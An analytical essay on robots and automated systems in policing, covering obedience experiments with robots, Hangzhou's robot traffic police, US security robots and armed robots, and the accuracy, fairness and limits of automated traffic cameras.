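Researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada tested whether people would obey a robot when they clearly wanted to stop. They adapted the method from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist pressed people to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. Instead of giving shocks, the Manitoba participants did a dull task, renaming image files on a computer, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked.

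When participants tried to quit, the experimenter first said, "Please continue. We need more data." If they insisted, the prompts became firmer, up to a statement that the experiment required them to continue. The session ended if they still refused, or after 80 minutes. The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and a Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall robot with a child-like voice, for the rest.

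*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, reports that 86 percent of participants worked the full 80 minutes for the human and 46 percent did so for the robot. People argued with the robot, offered it compromises and reminded it that they were free to go, but many carried on. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

The robot's tiny size and childlike voice may explain part of the gap between 86 and 46 percent, and Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, limit their conclusion to "our particular robot". Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, later ran a series of experiments with different robot bodies and a robot that a person controlled remotely. About half of participants again kept going on a robot's orders. The researchers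 found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggest that its perceived status as an authority may matter more.

Much of the robot's status probably came from the university. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers as saying that people may see a person, rather than the robot, as the authority. A participant who kept renaming files may have been trying to help the scientists, who had invited him and seemed to need his data. People have no such relationship with a robot they meet on the street, unless they see it as acting for the police.

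### A blocked exit and a table of food

A field study in Sydney was more like a real public encounter because the people in it had not volunteered. On two Sunday afternoons, researchers put a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, in front of a building's exit. It told everyone who approached that the exit was closed and directed them to another 30 metres away.

At first the robot only spoke and held a sign, and 29 of 37 people (78 percent) went to the other exit. The researchers then took away the sign and made the robot more forceful. If someone kept coming, it raised its body and spread its arms, moving faster if the person was walking faster. This time 29 of 48 people (60 percent) obeyed. The second group rated the robot more aggressive than the first group had (2.35 against 1.73 out of 5), though a couple of people said it wasn't intimidating at all and looked cute.

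Aggression clearly didn't increase obedience, but the study is too weak to establish that it reduced it. If aggression had no effect, a difference this large would still arise by chance about one time in 13. The gentle version was also tested first on both days, and only it had a sign, which may have persuaded some people by itself. Among people who met the forceful robot, those who disobeyed did not find it significantly more aggressive than those who obeyed did.

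The Sydney researchers took the results as a hopeful sign for robot security guards. But the robot stood in front of the door and the button that opened it, so people may have found it easier to walk 30 metres than to squeeze past. The researchers did not test how many people would have obeyed a human guard, or a sign on an unattended barrier.

A robot that only watched did almost nothing to stop people from taking food in an experiment described by ZME Science. Guy Hoffman of Cornell University and his colleagues left food on a table marked "reserved" in a student common room and filmed hundreds of people walking past. When nobody guarded the table, 8 percent took some food, compared with 7 percent when a robot was beside it and 2 percent when a person sat there. Some students helped themselves just to see how the robot would react, and one said, "It's not listening. It's a robot, we could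 take a cookie."

The robot's eyes moved around the room, but it didn't speak or object. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University who was not part of the team, thought people were unlikely to believe that it could protest or report them. Hoffman suspected that people behave better when they feel judged, not merely monitored. Speed cameras complicate his explanation, because drivers slow down for them even though they don't judge anyone in that sense. But drivers can be fined, while the students expected no consequences.

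### Following a robot out of a fire

In the last of three pilot studies in *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024), researchers in London asked 50 people to imagine meeting an unfamiliar robot that gave them an instruction. They asked participants whether they would comply, and then whether they would if a specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had sent the robot.

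| The robot's instruction | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it to the assembly point during a fire alarm | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over a driving licence or other ID | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug a malfunctioning robot's internet cable | 32% | 44% |

The request for ID is the most like policing, and only about a quarter of people would have agreed to it. This may not show much about how people respond to robots, because the study didn't test the same request from a human, and many people would also refuse to give their driving licence to a stranger. A specialist's backing didn't help much either. The 12-point increase was six people, who had all just answered the same question without the specialist and might have guessed what the researchers expected.

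An earlier pilot, in which 46 people watched videos, compared a robot with a head and torso to a small box on wheels. People were more willing to follow the human-like robot from a fire (93 percent versus 79 percent) but less willing to give it their ID (25 percent versus 38 percent). Some thought the human-like robot's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide. With so few participants, the ID difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support making robots look like officers to get people to cooperate.

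In the remaining pilot, researchers asked 50 people which reassurance would best persuade them. For the fire and the cable, the most common first choice was for the robot to repeat the instruction. For the ID check, it was for the robot to explain that it was choosing people at random, but only 15 people ranked this highest, and its average score was almost the same as that of a statistic about earlier checks. Police in the Brisbane breath-test trial gave drivers a similar explanation to show neutrality.

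### Why obedience isn't legitimacy

Researchers often treat a person who follows a robot as a person who trusts it. Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people why they would comply with a robot, without mentioning trust. One person who would follow the robot from a fire said, "I have no idea where else i would be expected to go". Others made up a reason for the robot's presence, such as checking whether visitors were supposed to be there. The researchers argue that people in an emergency may not feel they have a choice, so their compliance can't show trust.

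Tankebe's objection to Tyler's surveys applies here too, because someone who obeys a robot for lack of an alternative may not believe that the robot, or whoever sent it, has the right to give the order. In Sydney, the researchers asked people whether the robot seemed aggressive, intelligent, human, safe and responsible, but not whether it had any right to close the exit. A person who turned around might have accepted the robot's authority, wanted to avoid a scene, or thought the door was broken.

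People may also obey orders that a robot has no right to give, so obedience doesn't show that an order should be followed. Polish researchers repeated a milder form of Milgram's experiment with a robot ordering the shocks, and Science in Poland reported that people will do harm when a robot tells them to.

A better experiment would ask people whether the robot was entitled to stop them, then measure whether they obeyed it when they could easily ignore it and nobody else was around. It would also test a human guard for comparison. If people obeyed both equally but thought only the human had the right to give orders, police could use robots to get people to comply and still lose some legitimacy.

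### Traffic robots in Hangzhou

Since 1 May 2026, police in Hangzhou have used 15 robots at intersections around the city's main tourist area and shopping districts. The robots are 1.88 metres tall, move on wheels and wear a black police cap and a reflective vest. They make standard traffic-police gestures with their arms in time with the lights, and use a large language model to answer questions about directions and parking.

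The robots watch for minor offences such as riding without a helmet or stopping past the line. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a robot telling a man, "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line." It asked him to move back and thanked him for his cooperation, and he moved. If someone ignores three reminders, the system sends a record to a police centre. Human officers still handle enforcement, as Popa (2026) notes in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*.

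This arrangement has some of the qualities people like about a roadside officer. The rider learns of his mistake immediately and can correct it without being fined. Cao Hui, who heads the robotics centre at SUPCON Information, which makes the robots, says the aim is to replace later punishment with a timely reminder. The wording is also courteous, although a rider might not enjoy hearing a loudspeaker describe his clothes and offence to everyone at the crossing.

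The results come from SUPCON. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, the company says that:

- the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings
- monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines have fallen by more than 40 percent
- the robots recognise violations with an accuracy above 95 percent

Reuters could not verify these figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its questions.

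The figure of 170,000 warnings by 20 August is hard to reconcile with earlier reports. In late June, after about eight weeks, People's Daily reported just over 25,000. The robots would have had to issue about 145,000 more in the next eight weeks, nearly six times as many as before. They may have worked longer hours or begun to detect more kinds of offence, or the company may have changed how it counts.

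The 647.7 hours of service that People's Daily reported are also puzzling. If that is the total for all 15 robots, each worked for less than an hour a day, although Cao told Reuters that they operate from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. If it is instead the time the whole squad was on duty, each robot gave a warning only about once every 23 minutes.

The accuracy figure could mean that 95 percent of the warnings were correct, or that the robots detected 95 percent of offences. In the first case, up to 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings may have gone to people who had done nothing wrong. A mistaken reminder does much less harm than a mistaken fine, which is a good reason to start with reminders.

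### Testing the 40 percent

The reported fall in offences may not mean that the robots reduced offending, because it's unclear who counted the "monthly cases". If these are offences that police recorded, the number could have fallen because robots gave reminders to riders whom officers would otherwise have written up. The trial of fair policing in American crime hot spots had a similar problem.

Even if fewer people broke the rules, the robots may not have been the cause. The city may have put them at the worst junctions, where offences would probably have fallen somewhat anyway after an unusually bad month. The weather and the number of tourists also changed between spring and summer. Police officers were sometimes at the same junctions, and People's Daily reported that one was directing traffic across the road from a robot.

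For a valid test, the city could pair similar intersections and randomly choose which one in each pair gets a robot. After several weeks, it could move each robot to the other intersection in its pair. Fixed cameras, set up the same way at every intersection, would have to count the offences, since the robots can't record anything where they aren't present. Researchers should compare the share of riders without helmets rather than the number, because the number would also fall if fewer people were riding.

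The test should also run long enough for people to get used to the robots. Some riders may behave well at first because a tall machine in a police cap is new to them, and then learn that it can't stop them. Students in the common room with the guarded food discovered this within minutes. The three-reminder rule might prevent this in Hangzhou, but only if riders know about it and the police act on the records.

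The city may not need a robot, since a loudspeaker attached to a traffic camera could make the same announcement. To compare them, some intersections should get a loudspeaker and others an officer. Finally, someone should interview the people who received warnings, because a fall in offences alone could show that the robots deter people, but not that anyone thinks the robots ought to be obeyed.

SUPCON says nearly 50 of its robots are working in about eight Chinese cities, and it expects almost 200 by the end of the year. This expansion makes a proper trial easier, because the company and the police could randomise the order in which intersections get robots.

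### Is China more willing to accept robots?

Chen, Wu and colleagues write in *Attitudes Toward AI‑powered Robots in Policing* (2026) that China can deploy police robots quickly and with little public resistance. They cite a survey in which 80 percent of people in China supported AI, compared with 39 percent in Australia. That survey asked about AI in general, so it may not predict how people feel about a robot correcting them in the street. China also restricts protest, so a lack of protest there is poor evidence of consent.

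Their own survey asked 1,194 Chinese police officers, not the public. The officers watched simulated videos of a "service robot" for public relations and community work and a "crime-fighting robot" for surveillance and investigation, and they preferred the crime-fighting robot. Officers who knew more about AI, had more training in it or felt more confident in their own authority tended to support both kinds. The public might prefer the service robot, since people are usually happier to get directions from a police robot than to be investigated by one.

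Police robots outside China also have limited powers. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe Xavier, a robot that patrolled public places in Singapore to look for people smoking where they shouldn't or parking mobility devices badly. It gave warnings and sent information to human officers, much as the Hangzhou robots do. In the United Arab Emirates, robots have greeted tourists and helped visitors in several languages at large events. People's reactions to a robot that only helps them can show whether they like it, but not whether they accept its authority.

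Chinese manufacturers hope to sell more such robots abroad. Zhang Guibing, an executive at the robotics company AiMOGA, told Reuters that the company sees a market in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where heat or constant rain makes traffic duty miserable for officers. He expects exporting to be complicated because each robot would have to work with the local police force's computer systems and comply with data-protection rules.

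### Robots in American car parks and stations

American security robots have mostly patrolled car parks, shopping centres and stations in the hope of deterring or recording an occasional crime, rather than correcting minor offences that happen every few minutes. Proof News, a nonprofit news organisation, found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, as it reported with 404 Media in *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*.

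This doesn't mean that 62 percent of such programmes fail. Proof News relied on news articles and contacting customers, so it probably missed deployments that got little publicity, whether they succeeded or failed. Some programmes were pilots that were always meant to end. The count also includes both police departments and private businesses, which have different reasons for renewing a contract.

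In Dublin, Ohio, a robot called DubBot patrolled a parking garage from July 2025 until May 2026. It identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). The city paid $128,080 for DubBot and a second robot that never went into service. After a refund, the experiment cost $67,548. A city spokeswoman said the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs".

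The city's stated reason was the robot's lack of usefulness, not public opposition. The robot recorded no incidents, but that doesn't prove it was useless. It might have deterred thieves, or the garage might have had no crime to find. To tell which, the city would have had to compare crime in the garage before and during the patrols, preferably alongside crime in a similar garage without a robot. Either way, the robot found nothing that needed police action in nearly ten months, which is a weak case for another contract.

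A trial at San Antonio's airport in 2024 was a clearer technical failure. The robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and didn't respond efficiently to a door alarm. After a month, the airport decided against a one-year lease that would have cost only $21,000.

The robot in New York's Times Square subway station seems to have failed in both ways. Like DubBot and the airport robot, it came from Knightscope, the company with the most contracts and most of the cancellations in the Proof News count. It worked the overnight shift until early 2024. Chen, Wu and colleagues attribute its removal to repeated vandalism, little use of its emergency button, and widespread worries about privacy and surveillance. The city didn't answer Proof News when asked why it hadn't renewed the programme, so it's unclear how much each problem mattered. The vandalism is also hard to interpret,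 because someone who damages a robot may object to surveillance or may be drunk.

In Salem, Oregon, three robots from another company, Daxbot, spent three months in a downtown parking garage to deter trespassers. They recorded licence plates, photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules and shared data with the police. The programme ended in April 2026 because, the city said, there was no more money for robot security. Complaints about the garage have since fallen sharply, but a police sergeant couldn't tell whether the patrols had a lasting effect or new traffic-calming devices were responsible. This evidence doesn't clearly show that the robots were ineffective or that people rejected them.

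A mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, also had Daxbots. In a video that spread online and ended up on *America's Funniest Home Videos*, one of them ordered a man called Adam Pioth to leave the premises, and he outwitted it. Pioth kept visiting the robots and noticed that they had stopped shouting at him about trespassing. He wrote "Goodbye my friend" online when they disappeared.

The campus didn't explain why its robots were gone. But Pioth's story shows that people can like a robot without accepting its authority. He liked the robots and accepted having them around, but he plainly didn't think he had to do what they told him. A survey that measured only comfort with security robots would have counted him as a supporter.

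Hangzhou may look like a success beside these programmes partly because the evidence comes from different sources. American cities have admitted disappointing results to reporters, while the favourable reports from Hangzhou come from the manufacturer and a state newspaper. The job also matters, because a robot that sees a rider without a helmet every few minutes has many chances to be useful, and the rider can comply in seconds. A missing helmet is also fairly unambiguous, whereas Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI can't handle the ambiguous situations that guards and police face every day.

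Knightscope responded to its cancellations by buying a company that supplies human guards, and it plans to use the guards alongside its robots. A person could then judge the situations the robots detect, as officials do with images from Queensland's phone-detection cameras. It is unclear whether this would save money, since the main attraction of robot guards was avoiding the cost of human ones.

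### The robot dog that came back

Public opposition led the New York Police Department to end its lease of a robot dog in 2021. The robot was a Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics machine that can climb stairs, and it carried cameras, lights and a two-way communication system. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called such robots "surveillance ground drones" and objected that police were testing them on low-income communities of colour. Critics also questioned the cost when the city's budget was tight.

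None of these objections was that the robot worked badly. A more capable robot would have strengthened some of them, because a machine that climbs stairs and sees well is also better at surveillance.

But the department later reinstated the programme and bought two of the robots, as Kelly (2025) reports in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*. By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, according to Boston Dynamics. Houston had three, the Massachusetts State Police two and Las Vegas one. These numbers come from the seller, but they conflict with the idea that Americans have simply turned against police robots.

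Spot's work differs from a security patrol because police send it into armed standoffs, hostage situations and chemical accidents, where it can spare an officer from danger. Most residents will never have to take an order from it. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, police used Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers, then used tear gas and arrested him. Spot can move around by itself, but a human operator watches its video and makes the decisions.

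Police departments can buy a robot dog without asking residents, so its spread is poor evidence that the public would accept a robot as an enforcer. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worries that calling the robot a dog makes people comfortable with police equipment. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, fears that too many robots could make the police seem less human and weaken their ties with communities. He still supports using robots in situations that the police have specified in writing beforehand, which would at least let residents know what uses they were being asked to accept.

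### Robots that carry weapons

In 2016, a man believed to have shot and killed five police officers in Dallas hid in a parking garage and threatened to kill more. Officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set them off, killing him. *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023) reports that, as of early 2023, this was the only known case of American local police using a robot to kill someone. Residents raised little objection to how he died, and a grand jury declined to indict the officers.

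San Francisco's police met much more resistance when they asked for permission in advance. In 2022, a new state law required cities to set policies on military-grade equipment, and the police proposed one that would let them kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and they had no better option. They owned 12 working robots that could carry explosives in an emergency. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy in the first of two votes. After a week of protest, including a letter from 51 organisations, the board sent it back to committee. Opponents argued that the policy would lead to needless violence and fall hardest on Black and Hispanic residents, whom police already shot at higher rates than white residents.

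Oakland police had raised the possibility of mounting a shotgun on a robot, but dropped the idea after a similar reaction.

Dallas police used a robot to kill a man who had apparently just killed five people, while San Francisco never used a robot under its policy on deadly force. The public response may have differed because Dallas residents were judging one act, whereas San Franciscans had to imagine every future case in which an officer might use the policy. In both cities, the decision to kill belonged to a person controlling the robot. Opponents in San Francisco objected to giving the police another way to use deadly force, so keeping a human in charge did not resolve their objection. A robot that could kill without a human decision would need much stricter limits.

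## Is machine enforcement neutral?

A traffic camera applies the same test to every car, and supporters of automated enforcement often argue that a machine therefore treats everyone the same. In Chicago, camera tickets matched the mix of drivers on the road much better than police stops did. But people choose the test, the machine flags some drivers who did nothing wrong, and some neighbourhoods get far more tickets than others. A machine that caught every offence would also enforce the law more strictly than lawmakers probably expected.

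### Turning a speed limit into code

A speed limit seems like the easiest law to automate, because a car either exceeds the limit or doesn't. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this by asking 52 computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, to write software that issues speeding tickets. The students worked separately, and each received the same record of a Toyota Prius's speed during a commute of about an hour, along with the speed limits on the route.

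*Strict-ish liability?*, from Practical Ethics, reports that the same drive led to anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) says a typical driver could get over 500 tickets in an hour on a route with at most two police cars.

The students disagreed over questions that the posted speed limit doesn't settle. Because a sensor keeps taking readings, they had to decide whether a driver who stays over the limit for a minute commits one offence or dozens. They also had to decide whether a longer stretch of speeding is more serious, and whether to ignore small excesses. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed, so a program with no tolerance would penalise someone who was trying to comply.

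Part of the spread came from the instructions. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that some students had to implement "the letter of the law", while others got a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. None of the students had legal training, and a government would presumably test its software before using it, so real speed cameras probably differ much less from one another. Still, the same law and the same data allowed very different results. When the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she said she would if she could add an exception for herself.

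Experienced people also disagree about how to turn law into formal rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders separately formalized the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3 percent matched in meaning. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because rules that look different can still give the same answer in most cases.

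In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) applied every reading of Italy's electoral law that a programmer could reasonably adopt to data from the 2022 general election. Which deputies won seats depended on the reading. Governments can't avoid this problem by having AI write the code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites research that found cases where language models' versions of the same EU provisions gave conflicting results.

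Traffic law is simpler than copyright or election law, but detecting illegal phone use with a camera is harder than detecting speeding. In Victoria, Australia, drivers may not hold or touch a mobile device, and someone has to decide whether a photo of a phone on a driver's lap shows the driver doing either.

### Tolerances are policy

Much of this freedom consists of choosing a few numbers. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and British police guidelines gave speeders some leeway too. These margins partly allow for measurement error and for drivers who can't hold an exact speed, but they also determine how many people are fined.

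In March 2021, Chicago's speed cameras began ticketing drivers at 6 mph over the limit instead of 10. The city issued more than 1.4 million tickets that year for speeds of 6 to 10 mph over, more than in the previous eight years combined, according to ProPublica's *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*. One driver, Rodney Perry, got eight tickets in 2021, five of them for going 6 or 7 mph over.

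The city said it was responding to a sharp rise in traffic deaths. Critics suspected it wanted money, since the proposal came with the annual budget and the new tickets could have raised about $50 million. Streetsblog Chicago's *Data* (2022) defends the lower threshold and argues that it slowed drivers. The cameras' consistency can't settle this argument, because they would have applied either threshold equally to everyone.

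Neutrality also requires openness, so a secret tolerance is not fully neutral. If the tolerance is published, drivers may treat it as the real limit, but residents can at least argue about the number, as Chicagoans did.

AI cameras that detect phone use require equivalent choices about how suspicious a photo must look before the software passes it on, and how sure the reviewers must be. Drivers may find it hard to learn what either threshold is. In 2025, a member of the Queensland Parliament asked the government what "business rules" its revenue officers use to decide whether an image shows an offence.

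### How rare offences produce false positives

Once people have settled the rule, the machine has to get the facts right. Even a small error rate produces many false positives, because nearly everyone who drives past a camera is obeying the law.

Suppose that 1,000,000 drivers pass a phone camera and 0.5 percent of them are using a phone. The software flags 95 percent of those drivers and 1 percent of the others. Human reviewers then approve 98 percent of the correct flags and 2 percent of the false ones. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such system:

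| | Using a phone | Not using a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 4,750 | 9,950 |
| Fined after human review | 4,655 | 199 |

The software classifies 99 percent of drivers correctly, yet two-thirds of its flags are false. The reviewers catch nearly all of these mistakes, but 199 innocent drivers still get a fine, which is about one in every 24 fines.

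If the cameras reduce phone use, the share of wrong fines rises. If only 0.1 percent of drivers used a phone, the same software and equally careful reviewers would fine 931 guilty drivers and still about 200 innocent ones, so more than one fine in six would be wrong.

The number of innocent drivers fined depends heavily on the reviewers. If they approved 10 percent of the false flags instead of 2 percent, 995 innocent drivers in the original example would get a fine. Hartzog and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of checking it. People show this bias even when they suspect that the system has malfunctioned.

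### What Australian audits found

*Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) reports on cameras that detect phone use and missing seatbelts. The cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software passed 147 images to human reviewers. The reviewers sent 7 of these to the police, who issued 6 fines.

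The reviewers therefore rejected about 95 percent of the flagged images, the same share as in Queensland. They also reject photos that are too unclear to prove anything, so this isn't purely a false-positive rate. Jenoptik, which runs the cameras, gave the auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of something that could pass for a phone.

Victoria's software flagged almost 15 percent of vehicles, while Queensland's flagged 1.3 percent of its assessments in 2024, or at most 2.6 percent of photos if it assessed each one twice. A driver doing nothing wrong in Victoria was probably much more likely than one in Queensland to have a stranger look at a photo of him, whether or not he was more likely to be fined.

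Reviewers who reject 19 out of every 20 flags are clearly not approving whatever the software flags. The risk of that may grow as the software improves, because a reviewer who sees mostly real offences has less reason to doubt the next photo. Victoria guards against this by having two people judge each photo independently after an initial check. A team leader settles disagreements, and the police make the final decision. The auditors concluded that the process reduces the risk of wrong fines.

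However, rejection rates don't measure how many of the final fines were wrong. Independent assessors would have to re-examine a random sample of fines to find that out, and check some of the images the software discarded to see how many offenders it missed. The Victorian auditors found that the justice department didn't verify some of the performance figures that Jenoptik reported about itself. The department also couldn't be certain which version of the AI software the cameras used from March 2024, a problem it fixed only in December 2025. That uncertainty makes it hard for the state to prove that it applied one standard to everyone.

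Neither state's audit compares error rates between groups of drivers. A small overall error rate could still mean repeated mistakes about the same people, for example if a seatbelt is harder to see against dark clothing.

Machines can also repeat one mistake thousands of times, whereas a careless officer's mistake affects one driver at a time. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *Speeding into the Future* cites a 2014 Chicago Tribune investigation of more than 4 million red-light tickets, which found that a malfunction had led the city to ticket thousands of drivers wrongly over seven years. Nobody had detected it before the newspaper's investigation. Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* reported in 2023 that Queensland's phone and seatbelt camera programme had wrongly penalised that many drivers. The review that followed covered both the AI and the manual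 checks.

### Who gets the tickets in Chicago

Even when tickets are accurate, some racial groups can receive more of them than others. ProPublica analysed 3.1 million red-light and speed-camera tickets that Chicago residents received from 2015 to 2019. Majority-Black ZIP codes received about four tickets per household, compared with more than three in majority-Hispanic ZIP codes and fewer than two in majority-white ones. In 2020, when Black and Latino workers were less likely to be able to work from home, the rate in majority-Black ZIP codes rose to more than three times that in majority-white ones.

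Chicago had spread both kinds of camera roughly evenly across the city, rather than putting more in Black neighbourhoods. ProPublica's main explanation is the design of the roads. Two roads with a 30 mph limit illustrate this. On West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighbourhood, a camera overlooks four lanes beside a fenced-in steel plant. In 2020 it issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit. On West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area, drivers have two lanes and must steer around a pedestrian island next to a park. The camera there issued five such tickets that year.

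The pattern goes beyond these two streets. The ten speed cameras that issued the most such tickets were all on four-lane roads, and six were in majority-Black areas. Of the ten that issued the fewest, eight were on two-lane roads and two were in majority-Black areas. The busiest cameras also tended to be in less densely populated neighbourhoods, where fewer pedestrians and parked cars slow drivers down. Seven of the ten red-light cameras that issued the most tickets stood within a block of an expressway entrance.

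These comparisons cover only the most extreme cameras. A busy four-lane road will also produce more tickets than a quiet street even if people drive the same way on both. Streetsblog Chicago disputes that road width explains the racial gap. A better test would compare tickets per passing car at every camera, on wide and narrow roads with similar traffic.

In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) used second-by-second speed records from hundreds of thousands of people in ten large American cities. They found that the time people spent speeding was roughly unrelated to neighbourhood demographics. This counts against the simple explanation for disparities in enforcement, that drivers in some neighbourhoods speed more. But the finding is an average over many roads, and it may not hold for the cars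 that pass a particular camera.

Late fees widen the gap further, so even when cameras apply the same rule to everyone, the same fine costs poor drivers more. A $100 ticket in Chicago could grow to $244, and a $35 ticket to $85. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago found that almost half of low-income residents' tickets incurred extra penalties, compared with 17 percent of upper-income residents' tickets. Perry's unpaid tickets and penalties added up to more than $700. The city clamped his car, and he took a second job to pay.

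The cameras' benefits may also be unevenly spread. The same researchers found that speed cameras reduced the expected number of fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15 percent. Black residents of Chicago die in traffic at twice the rate of white residents. If the cameras prevent deaths on the most dangerous roads, people in the most heavily ticketed neighbourhoods may gain the most from them. Narrowing the roads might save the same lives without fining anyone, which a city official called "the ideal outcome".

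Safety is a weaker defence in Washington, DC. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law cites a report that found people in heavily segregated Black neighbourhoods received 17 times as many tickets per person as those in segregated white ones, although crashes per person were about the same. Tickets per resident can mislead where many drivers live elsewhere, but commuters would have to receive a very large share of the tickets to explain a gap of that size.

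### Cameras and officers on the same roads

Comparing neighbourhoods can't show whether officers would be fairer than cameras. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) compared Chicago's speed-camera tickets and police stops with the people actually driving on each road. Where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54 percent of camera tickets but about 70 percent of police stops, according to a summary by the University of Sydney (2024). Where half of the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for about half of the tickets but less than 20 percent of the stops.

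The University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* estimated the race of drivers on each road from phone location data, of people stopped by officers from police reports, and of drivers ticketed by cameras from the neighbourhood where each ticket was sent. The neighbourhood gives only a guess, because the driver may differ from his neighbours or may have borrowed the car. But errors in these guesses would have to be very large to explain the difference between 54 and 70 percent. The researchers don't know why cameras ticketed Black drivers slightly more than their share, and didn't examine other factors such as age.

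In *Man vs. machine*, Quintanar (2017) used cameras in Lafayette, Louisiana, as a benchmark for who speeds. Tickets issued by police officers were consistently more likely than camera tickets to go to women. *Man vs. Machine*, a working-paper version, reports that they were also more likely to go to Black drivers. Officers can choose whom to stop and whom to let off, and either choice could produce these differences.

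Cameras seem less biased than officers per ticket, but they issue far more tickets. In 2013, Washington's speed cameras issued over 580,000 and its police officers about 80,000. If Black drivers received the same shares of these tickets as on Chicago's evenly mixed roads, they would get about 313,000 from cameras and 56,000 from officers. A city could therefore reduce bias and still take more money from Black drivers, unless it lowered the fines. But the red-light camera experiment suggests that many Black Americans would accept a higher risk of a fine to avoid a search or worse.

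### Should a machine catch everyone?

Hartzog and colleagues argue that perfect enforcement would be a problem even if the machine made no mistakes. Legislators wrote most laws when enforcement took time and money, and they could expect officers to catch only some offenders, put serious offences first and excuse people with a good reason. If a machine removes these limits, the law has a different effect even though its wording stays the same.

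In the speeding experiment, for example, 500 tickets at Chicago's lowest fine of $35 would cost a driver $17,500 for one trip to work. Legislators who thought $35 was a fair penalty for speeding probably didn't intend that total. A sensible program would count each stretch of speeding as one offence, but a driver who commutes every day could still owe thousands of dollars a year.

A second argument is that programmers have to decide in advance how the system will respond, so they may not allow for unforeseen circumstances, such as someone speeding to get a patient to hospital. Hartzog and colleagues also mention a self-driving car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records that it stopped, because its wheels weren't turning.

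Their most ambitious argument is that people need to be able to break the law. Civil disobedience has helped to change unjust laws, and obeying the law means little if nobody can break it. The argument is more convincing against machines that prevent offences than against machines that punish them, since a driver can still speed past a camera and pay the fine. When Hartzog presented the experiment at a conference, he said that perfect prevention was the more serious problem.

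Hartzog and colleagues would allow automation, but they propose that a government which automates one part of enforcement should deliberately keep another part slow and human. For instance, people should review the evidence if cameras find the offences, and hear the appeals if software also decides who is guilty. In some cases they would also let the public use countermeasures that make surveillance harder.

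The obvious reply is that discretion lets bias in. *Driving While Black and Brown*, a summary from the civil liberties group ACLU of Northern California (2026), makes this argument about minor offences that officers can ignore or pursue, such as expired registration tags and tinted windows. It reports that police in Sacramento stopped Black drivers disproportionately in 2023 and 2024, mostly for minor violations that posed little danger.

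Leniency can be biased too. *Detecting Racial Bias in Speed Discounting* (2010) examined how Boston officers sometimes did drivers a favour by writing down a lower speed than they had observed. Minority officers were harsher than white officers to all drivers, and especially to minority drivers. Racial bias in leniency therefore doesn't have to come from white officers. A driver's fine also depended partly on which officer happened to stop him.

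Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias, but their defence of inefficiency doesn't fully answer this objection. A society that wants fewer tickets can raise the tolerance for everyone or switch cameras on at random times, without having officers choose who escapes. Countermeasures would spread leniency less fairly, because they help the drivers who know about and can afford them.

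Random leniency doesn't separate emergencies from other cases, so somebody still has to consider explanations. Unlike an officer at the roadside, an official could judge a written explanation without seeing the driver's name, face or address, and the government could publish how often officials accept each kind of excuse. This would preserve mercy while removing some of the information that bias depends on. It would work only if people of all backgrounds sent in their explanations, which depends on how easily they can contest a penalty.

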